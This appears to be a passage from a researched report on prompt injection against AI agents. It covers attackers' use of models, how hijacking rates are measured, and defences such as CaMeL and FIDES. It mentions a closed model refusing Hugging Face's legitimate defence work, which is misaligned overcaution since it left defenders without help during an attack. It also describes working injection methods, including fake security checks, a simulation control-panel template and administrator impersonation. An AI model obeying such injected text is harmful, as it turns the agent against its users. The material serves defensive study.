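A ban by one company would have caused this attacker little trouble, because the attacker had other models to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* lists four more Chinese models that the attacker had set up, as well as limited tests of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

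Google's exploit_agent is stronger evidence that attackers run models outside any provider's control. Otto reports that it combined locally hosted models with frontier models (the most advanced ones). It is unclear how well the system would work with the local models alone. If it depends on a frontier model for the hardest steps, that model's provider could still stop much of the attack.

Unit 42 and Fagerland both learned about their attackers from records the attackers had left exposed. An attacker who runs a local model and secures its logs would escape both this kind of discovery and any provider's monitoring. There may be more such campaigns than the public record suggests, but nobody can estimate how many from the careless attackers who got caught.

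### What a provider can do

A provider can monitor usage for signs of an attack because it sees the user's instructions, the model's tool calls and often the results. Thousands of requests aimed at the networks of unrelated organisations would stand out, especially at several requests a second. In the espionage campaign, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

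Classifiers make large-scale monitoring possible by flagging suspicious sessions for blocking or investigation. Attacks are hard to tell apart from legitimate work because authorised security testers also scan networks and try passwords. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in 1,000 security-related sessions is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Among a million such sessions, it would catch 950 attacks and flag 19,980 innocent sessions, or about 21 for every attack caught. Automatically blocking every flagged session would mostly affect legitimate users, while having investigators review them all would be slow and expensive.

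Bans stop an attacker only until they find another way in, and a stolen API key provides one. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, with the use billed to that customer. Anthropic says the activist who targeted political organisations ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack others. The key's owner pays for the attacker's use, and the provider's records point to the wrong organisation. In such cases, cancelling the key and warning its owner is more useful than banning the owner. An investigator should also check whether the account holder was the person giving the orders.

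The provider can also reserve the models that are best at hacking for customers it has vetted. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more advanced Fable and Mythos models, and says that safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the company can count only the misuse it detects, and attackers may not have needed a stronger model.

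Restricted access also gives attackers a reason to target whoever has it. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. But if a provider shares a restricted model with outside testers and business partners, their security matters as much as its own.

### What these limits cost defenders

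The same safeguards can block people trying to stop an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first asked a closed model, available only through its provider, to help with its defence. Forlini reports that the model refused because of its safety rules. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help fend off the attack.

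Defenders often need help with the same material as attackers, such as malicious code or a list of stolen passwords. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the espionage campaign. A provider can relax restrictions for approved security teams, but this helps in an emergency only if the team already has approval. Small organisations that have never had a serious break-in are the least likely to have it.

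This is part of a larger argument about open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that these models could enable widespread and devastating cyberattacks, and has said that governments may need to restrict them. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Others argue that open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. The Hugging Face case supports this second view, but it is a single case, and a closed model that recognised a legitimate defender would have worked just as well. New restrictions couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded, but they might keep attackers from getting more capable models.

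### Why defences against injection don't help

Defences against prompt injection protect the user's control of an agent, so they don't help when the user is the attacker. Filters that scan incoming emails and web pages find no hostile text, because the harmful instructions come from the user. If the software requires the user's approval for dangerous actions, the attacker can simply give it. An attacker who controls the computer the agent runs on can also remove any limits on what the agent can reach. A perfectly injection-resistant agent would even be slightly more useful to a criminal, because the victim could not plant text to divert it from its task.

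The ordinary methods of computer security still work when the attacker is an agent rather than a person. A stolen password is useless once its owner has changed it, and exploit_agent can't use a flaw that the owner has fixed. But defenders have to act faster against an agent. An organisation that takes a week to install an urgent fix gives an automated attacker a week to find its unpatched systems. Agents may be easier to notice than careful human intruders, since Otto reports that Google's analysts found the tools traded stealth for speed and left noisy traces. Even so, an alert at night is of little use if the attacker needs only three hours and nobody reads the alert until morning.

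Injection defences do matter when a weaponised attack includes a hijack. The group that wanted the unreleased Claude model planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used to run automated evaluations. The system revealed the vendor's API keys, which the group then used to power attacks on the vendor and others. Better injection defences could have protected the keys, as could keeping them out of the evaluation system. Neither would have stopped the group from running its own agents on keys obtained another way.

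## Measuring how easily an agent can be hijacked

In 2026, Anthropic measured how often attackers could hijack agents running on its model Claude Opus 5. Success rates ranged from 0% of attempts, against agents browsing the web with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, to 91%, when an automated attacker that had practised on the same tasks targeted coding agents with some safeguards off. A hijacking rate depends on the task, the attacker and the safeguards as well as the model, so interpreting it requires knowing the test conditions.

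### Setting up a test

A tester first chooses a surface, a kind of place where an attacker can write and the agent will read, such as an email, web page or code file. VentureBeat gives an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 safety report for the model. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts to hijack Opus 4.6 failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

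The tester also sets the attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to forward a password-reset email. If the goal is obviously harmful, a model may refuse both because the request is dangerous and because it comes from a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues used a swarm of AI agents as the attacker and chose harmless goals, to test whether models would refuse solely because the stranger had no authority. In one scenario, a user books a chemistry tutor, and the attacker uses injected text to try to make the agent record someone's blood pressure.

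How easily an attacker can hijack an agent depends on how many tries they get and what they learn between them. A fixed attack uses text written in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the agent's behaviour, so its later tries can be much better than the first.

The tester then decides which safeguards to leave on. Many of Anthropic's products use probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Some also offer "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Turning these safeguards off lets the tester measure the model alone instead of the product that people use.

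An agent can also score well because it never read the attack or couldn't do its job. For its browser tests, Anthropic selects scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that type commands into a terminal, also ran tasks without an injection to see how well the agents normally worked.

### Judging success by what the agent did

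The most direct way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to have a program compare the agent's tool calls, files and messages with the attacker's goal. The result depends on the exact rule for success. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the right inputs, so a hijacked agent that got one number wrong would count as having resisted.

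Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks on 19 models in two ways. An AI judge found that the injection had influenced the agent in 19.6% of runs on average, and programs that checked for specific traces, such as a change to a protected file, found them in 15.4%. They instructed the judge not to count an agent as hijacked merely for noticing or quoting the injected text.

In the hacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. The official success rate for attacks against it was 8.5%, because most attacks also had to leave no sign of themselves in the agent's answer to count as successful. The 16% figure would matter more to a company worried about stolen data.

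Asking a model whether a page contains an injection is a poor way to measure whether it will obey one. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models twice on the same hostile web pages, once as a classification test and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection during the task, it also flagged that injection as an attack in the classification test.

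### Rates per attempt and per scenario

The attack success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. Success within *k* attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first *k* attempts succeeds. Resistance after *k* attempts is the share of scenarios in which all *k* fail, which equals 100% minus success within *k* attempts.

The rate per attempt is most useful for estimating the risk from an attacker who sends the same email to many people. At 0.1% per attempt, an email read by a million agents would hijack 1,000 of them on average. The chance of success within *k* attempts is more relevant when an attacker has one valuable target and is willing to keep trying.

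The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Competitors in the contest could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of roughly 272,000 attempts, but 12.8% of roughly 68,000 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report the share of attempts, which is better because it includes the failures that competitors chose not to submit.

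### What 2.0% within 15 tries means

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that an attacker has a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts, on a benchmark of attacks from a public competition. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of all 15 failing would be (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.98 gives *p* = 1 − 0.98<sup>1/15</sup>, or about 0.13%.

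But Anthropic measured 0.2% on a single attempt, about one and a half times as much. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give a 2.2% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

The calculation goes wrong because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 6% of attempts succeed in 33 out of 1,000 scenarios and none succeed in the other 967. The average success rate is then 0.2% per attempt, and the average chance of success within 15 attempts is 2.0%, which matches both of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic found even stronger clustering when Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

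Clustering makes extrapolation risky. If every attempt had a 0.13% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 24% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. In the invented example, the attacker's chance would never exceed 3.3%, however many attempts they made.

Attempts also stop being independent when an attacker learns from them, which can push the success rate well above what the formula predicts. The benchmark behind the 2.0% used ready-made attacks, so it didn't measure this effect. When Kurakin and colleagues let their swarm reuse successful strategies from one scenario in the next, resistance after 150 tries fell from 35% to 5% for one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

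### How adaptive attacks overturned early results

AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024, gives an agent simulated tools for tasks such as email and banking, then hides a prewritten injection in a tool's output. This makes it easy to compare models on the same attacks. But by mid-2025 these attacks no longer worked on the leading models, according to Kurakin and colleagues. A near-zero attack success rate could then mean that a model was robust, or only that it resisted old attacks.

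Research had already suggested that testing defences against fixed attacks could be misleading. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences and bypassed all of them with adaptive attacks, with success rates consistently above 50%.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

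Nasr and colleagues used an automated search, one of their attack methods, against two defences that change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to distinguish trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In the search, a language model proposes variations on an injection, software tries them on the defended agent and scores the results, and the model then rewrites the most promising ones. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

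One successful injection was disguised as a security check that had to come before the user's task, so reminding the agent of that task, as Prompt Sandwiching does, did little good.

People also broke these defences in an online contest with more than 500 participants, producing 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not measure how much effort each successful attack took. They argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can beat it with a day's use of a cluster of ordinary processors. That is a sensible standard for someone who claims to have solved the problem. A company choosing a product should also care about how much an attack costs, because a criminal may look for an easier target if the attack is expensive.

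### What 464 human attackers found

In a competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, 464 people, rather than search software, attacked 13 models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition, offered $40,000 in prizes, and hid the models' names from participants. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

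Despite the 0.5% rate, participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. On every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Small differences between models mean little, because participants chose which models to attack and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

Attacks that beat the strongest model also worked best against the others. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on every model in the competition. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much more vulnerable model, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones could therefore make it seem almost invulnerable.

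One attack template told the model that it was inside a simulation with a special control panel. With minor changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios Gray Swan designed and against nine models. A single idea can defeat agents doing quite different jobs, which is another reason not to treat scenarios as independent.

Most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to hijack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off. It is unclear whether other models would show the same difference.

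### Adapting attacks from real websites

Chen and colleagues built most of their benchmark from injections that people had placed on real websites, taken from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. This avoids a common weakness of tests that use invented attacks, which may not resemble what agents encounter.

Chen and colleagues chose 1,024 tasks for their adaptive test and allowed up to 64 attempts on each. The attacker tried the original injection first. After a failure, one AI model reviewed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection. A program checked whether each attempt had achieved the attacker's goal by examining the agent's answer, the changes it had made to files and messages, or both.

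The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across seven models. After adaptation, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. The table shows four of the models, and all its figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, to change the agent's answer | Adapted, to change files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
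| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

The fixed attacks even misranked the models. Kimi K2 looked more robust than Sonnet 5 against them, but against the adapted attacks it was the most vulnerable of the seven models and Sonnet 5 was the least vulnerable.

Repetition may explain some of the increase, since the original injection had one chance and the adapted versions had up to 63 more. But it can't explain all of it, because even if every attempt had an independent chance of success, 64 attempts at Kimi K2's original rate would succeed on only about 32% of tasks.

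Attackers found it much easier to alter what Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 told the user than to make the models change something. A false answer can still do harm, for example by giving the user a fraudster's phone number, but the user has a chance to question it, which they don't get if the agent has already sent a message.

### When the attacker is a swarm of agents

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a more intelligent attacker that had more tries. It was a swarm of eight teams of two agents, and each agent could test 20 injections, for a maximum of 320 per scenario. The agents could see the best injections found so far and leave notes for one another.

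Gemini 4 Argon ran the attacking agents and was the most robust target. It resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 after the full 320. The attacking agents succeeded in 13 scenarios in the first 150 tries and in another 21 in the next 170, so resistance was not levelling off. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in only 10 scenarios after all 320 tries, and three open-weight models resisted in one each.

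The attacker's strength made a large difference. When less capable models ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 97% to 100% of scenarios after 150 tries. A company that tested with one of those attackers could have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was almost impossible to hijack. The result also suggests that a good score can go out of date even if the agent doesn't change, because attackers will get better models.

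These figures probably overstate how often the same attacker could seriously harm a Google customer. The researchers switched off the defences outside the model, and many models would be more suspicious of a request to steal data than of one to record blood pressure. Kurakin and colleagues reply that harmless steps can add up to a harmful action. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but together they make a ransomware attack.

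A smaller test targeted Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's defences on. The model had resisted in only one of 100 scenarios in the main experiment. This time, a version of the swarm using a weaker attacking model hijacked it in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. The defences may explain much of the lower rate, but the goals, the attacker and the number of tries also differed.

### What developers report about their own models

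System cards are the main source of figures for commercial models. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attack attempts against browser agents succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. The later card for Opus 5 breaks the results down by attempt and by scenario. The table combines its results with those from a harder coding test that Anthropic added in September 2026, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5 had extended reasoning on in all four tests.

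| Test of Opus 5 | Tries per scenario | Successful without extra safeguards | Successful with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | None |
| Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
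| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 18.21% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios |

The extra safeguards were auto mode in the browser test and probes alone in the other three.

Recording no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is impressive, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of those that agents encounter, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes in about one of every 20 such tests. The scenarios were not a random sample, and new kinds of attack could succeed more often.

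Test results can also depend on which model the attacks were written for. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 110 browser scenarios using attacks first tried against the older Opus 4.7. Auto mode again stopped every attack, but attackers who revised their text in response to Fable 5.1 and auto mode might have got through.

A good result can change quickly when the attacker gets stronger. Gray Swan trained the new coding attacker for longer and on a wider range of attacks than its predecessor. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive to the attacker, because it practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Anthropic still plans to make this its main coding test, which is sensible because the old one could reveal little more.

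A benchmark made of fixed attacks can also become harder. On the version used in the worked example, Opus 5 had a 2.0% failure rate within 15 attempts. After Gray Swan added newer scenarios and attacks, Opus 5's rate rose to 4.8%. Fable 5.1's rate on the new version was 1.0%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

Some of the change for Opus 5 may have come from another safeguard, the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop its newest models from helping with dangerous cyber or biology work. These classifiers can send a request to an older model, and the September tests included this fallback. When Anthropic repeated the original coding test, 57% of the requests to Opus 5 that got a valid response went to Opus 4.8, and the attack success rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. None of the requests to Sonnet 5 went to an older model,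 and its rate barely changed.

The effect was even clearer for Fable 5.1. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts when probes were off, but every success came from a request that Opus 4.8 had answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the classifier may have sent the requests that were easiest to exploit to Opus 4.8. The combined rate is more relevant to customers because they cannot choose which model handles a suspicious request.

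OpenAI reports its results differently, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average in August 2026, and direct attacks about 0.05% of the time. Someone who saw only the lower figure might seriously underestimate the risk to an agent that reads email.

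Comparisons also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published the results for Fable 5.1 about two months before Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for its successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November.

### Why "nearly solved" and "not solved" can both be right

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, citing a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that prompt injection is "quite far from solved". Good data supports both claims, but the tests measured different things. Anthropic tested a complete product with up to ten attempts per scenario, while Google DeepMind tested models without their external defences, against an attacker that could revise its text hundreds of times.

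Two of the browser tests included Sonnet 5, which makes the difference easier to see. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks within 64 attempts. In Anthropic's test of the same model, attacks succeeded in 7% of scenarios within ten attempts without safeguards, and in none with auto mode on. Chen and colleagues ran the model in their own test environment, outside Anthropic's product, and many of their attacks only had to change its answer. When the goal was to change something else, their success rate was 8%. That is close to Anthropic's 7%, but the tests differ in so many ways that this may be a coincidence.

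Which result is more relevant depends on the attacker. Someone who copies an old injection onto a web page will rarely hijack the best current products. The adaptive tests better represent a determined attacker with a valuable target. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

This point is fair for an agent that a company built for itself. It is weaker for a product anyone can buy, because an attacker can test attacks on their own account and send the victim only the version that works. The provider might notice the tests, but the victim would not. Testing this way is less useful if the victim's agent has different tools, instructions or permissions.

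Anthropic's own coding test is the strongest evidence that the problem is not nearly solved. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker hijacked Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. That test left out the auto mode classifier, which might have blocked many of the harmful tool calls. The browser tests included the classifier but used a much less persistent attacker. Neither test measured how often a patient, adaptive attacker would get past both safeguards.

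## Designing an agent so that a hijack does little harm

A determined attacker can still hijack a well-defended agent, so builders should plan for an injection that succeeds. David C describes the damage to plan for as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The most reliable way to reduce that damage is to limit what the agent can access and do, so builders should set those limits before choosing a model or buying a filter.

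### Limiting what meets in one session

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft.

Of the three ingredients, a route for sending data out is the easiest to overlook. Any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show a link can leak stolen data, and EchoLeak used an image. Willison notes that companies usually fix such flaws by blocking that route. This works for a product one company controls, but people who connect tools from several makers can combine all three ingredients themselves, and no single company can then fix the result.

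The lethal trifecta describes theft, but a hijacked agent can delete files or pay a false invoice without sending any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases with broader categories. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes content that an attacker could have written.
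- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Starting a new session clears an attacker's text from the context, unless the agent saved some of it to memory.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. The builder can block this attack in three ways. The first is to let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, but then it ignores most of the mail its owner wants help with, and an injection could still arrive from a friend's hijacked account. The second is to keep private data away from the assistant, so that the attacker has nothing to steal, but then it can't manage the inbox. The third, usually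 the most practical, is to let the assistant read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Other agents suit other combinations. Meta suggests that a web research agent could visit any site and fill in forms, as long as its browser isn't logged in to the user's accounts. An agent can also change combination partway through a task. It could research a question on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to be one-way because an attacker's text may still be in the agent's context.

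David C passes on an even simpler rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Cline's developers broke this rule when they let Claude Code run commands while it read bug reports from strangers. A stranger on GitHub can't run commands on a project's machines, so under this rule Claude Code couldn't have run them while reading those reports.

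An agent that follows the Rule of Two can still do some harm. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer.

### Separating the plan from the data

Many useful tasks need all three properties. In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting such tasks between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, turns this idea into a working system and closes a gap in Willison's design.

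Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with an example. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
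2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and stores it. The privileged model never sees its text.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted, because it came from an email that an outsider could have written.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which allows only trusted recipients. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter can ask the user.

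Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the user's password resets. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards anything. A cleverer attacker might claim that Bob has a new address. The program would then run as written and send Bob's message to the attacker. Willison's original design had no defence against this, but CaMeL's policy check catches it because the address is untrusted.

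The tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. They record where each value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). A policy can therefore also stop the assistant from sending a confidential document to a trusted colleague who isn't allowed to see it.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL ensures that the agent takes only the actions in a plan based on trusted input. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program follows, but it can't add a new one. This holds however persuasive the text is, because the model that makes the plan never reads it.

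The guarantee doesn't cover what the quarantined model writes. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the email can contain instructions to leave something out, and the summary may mislead them. CaMeL also trusts the user's request and the tool descriptions, so it doesn't protect against the poisoned descriptions that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

Data can also leak without appearing in any message. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a program that takes a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. Someone who can count the requests learns the number, although no request contains it.

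The protection against false addresses and leaks depends on policies that people must write and maintain. Tallam and Miller expect this to become difficult in organisations with hundreds of tools. CaMeL also applies each policy to one tool call at a time. A security team might require an agent to close every incident ticket it opens before finishing, but Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no natural way to express such a rule. Their extension checks the whole plan against rules of this kind before any tool runs.

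A more serious gap appears when agents give work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator could call one agent to search a database and another to send messages. All three used CaMeL, without any additional policies. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email job applicants' data to an outside address, then asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack.

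The coordinator and the database agent both followed their plans. But the coordinator included the untrusted summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request as if it came from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. Since only 0.2% succeeded before the fix, few attacks in the benchmark probably exploited the gap, but an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target it.

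### How FIDES differs

CaMeL's privileged model plans without seeing what the tools return, so it struggles with a request such as "do whatever is on the to-do list in this email". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model plan one step at a time. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model and shows it only a label. The model can pass the hidden text to a tool or ask a quarantined model about it.

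Suppose a user wants the agent to check the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model can have the quarantined model check for such a request and restrict its answer to "yes" or "no". An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't put an instruction in it. If the planning model reads the emails in full, FIDES treats the whole context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions, such as payments, from that point on.

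Without these policy checks, some injections succeed even when the text is hidden. Costa and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-4o with AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without policy checks. The 21 succeeded because the planning model sometimes opened the hidden text and carried on. With the checks on, they counted no successful injections against either agent.

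### What separation costs

Policy checks also block legitimate work. Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo without any attacks, and the table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
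| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks make an ordinary agent complete fewer tasks. FIDES recovers much of that loss, except on travel tasks, where the checks rarely interfere and GPT-4o had trouble working with hidden text. FIDES did better on those tasks with a more capable model, OpenAI's o1, completing 68% of them. Some losses are unavoidable because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the defence is meant to prevent.

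The results for CaMeL vary more. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo from the original paper. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to compare it with other defences. In that test, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The choice of model or the adaptation may explain some of the difference. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in task completion from defences like CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%, compared with agents without them.

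Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison with an undefended agent is unfair because it ignores the work of approving the agent's actions. In practice, companies make a person approve actions such as sending money or deleting files. The researchers therefore counted the tasks that agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini could finish without any approvals. The ordinary agent, which needed approval for every consequential action, finished 24.3%. FIDES, which needed approval only for actions that failed a policy check, finished 50.1%. A version that gave the planning model information about the policies in advance finished 59.1%.

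This makes separation look much better for agents that would otherwise need constant supervision. The argument is less persuasive to someone who already lets an agent run unsupervised, because they would mainly notice the agent doing less useful work.

Separation also takes time and computing power. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to the extra steps of writing a program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a design based on CaMeL added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used, and one based on FIDES added 29.6 times as many. The FIDES design added more because it sent the planning model the full history at every step.

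The same tests revealed a weakness specific to agents that work from a screen. These agents have to look at a page to know where to click, so an attacker can mislead them with an image even while they follow an approved plan. Additional models that checked the screen struggled to tell fake cookie banners from real ones, and an attack that altered the page's pixels got past them.

### Training the model to resist

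A browser agent has to read untrusted pages to decide what to do next, so separation suits it poorly and its safety depends heavily on the model. Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by its source. When instructions conflict, the model should put those from the system and developer first, then the user's, then anything a tool returns.

A model trained to resist a fixed collection of attacks remains vulnerable to new ones, so OpenAI trained another model to invent new attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one attack found this way. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions to resign. When the user later asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

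*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI expanded this approach that year. GPT-Red is an attacking model trained at the same time as the models it attacks. In each round, the training software gives a defending model an ordinary task and lets the attacker alter one tool result or a few files. The attacker can test different versions on the defender before submitting one. The attacker earns a reward if its attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its task. If the defender didn't have to finish the task, it could earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

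As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. When it faced only one defender, it often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the equivalent training stage of its recent main models.

An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices through Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 by posing as a trusted administrator. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

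OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues then had GPT-Red attack the finished model in scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, and fewer than 4% of the attacks succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of attacks in a test of forged reasoning, a technique that Ye and colleagues also studied, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1.

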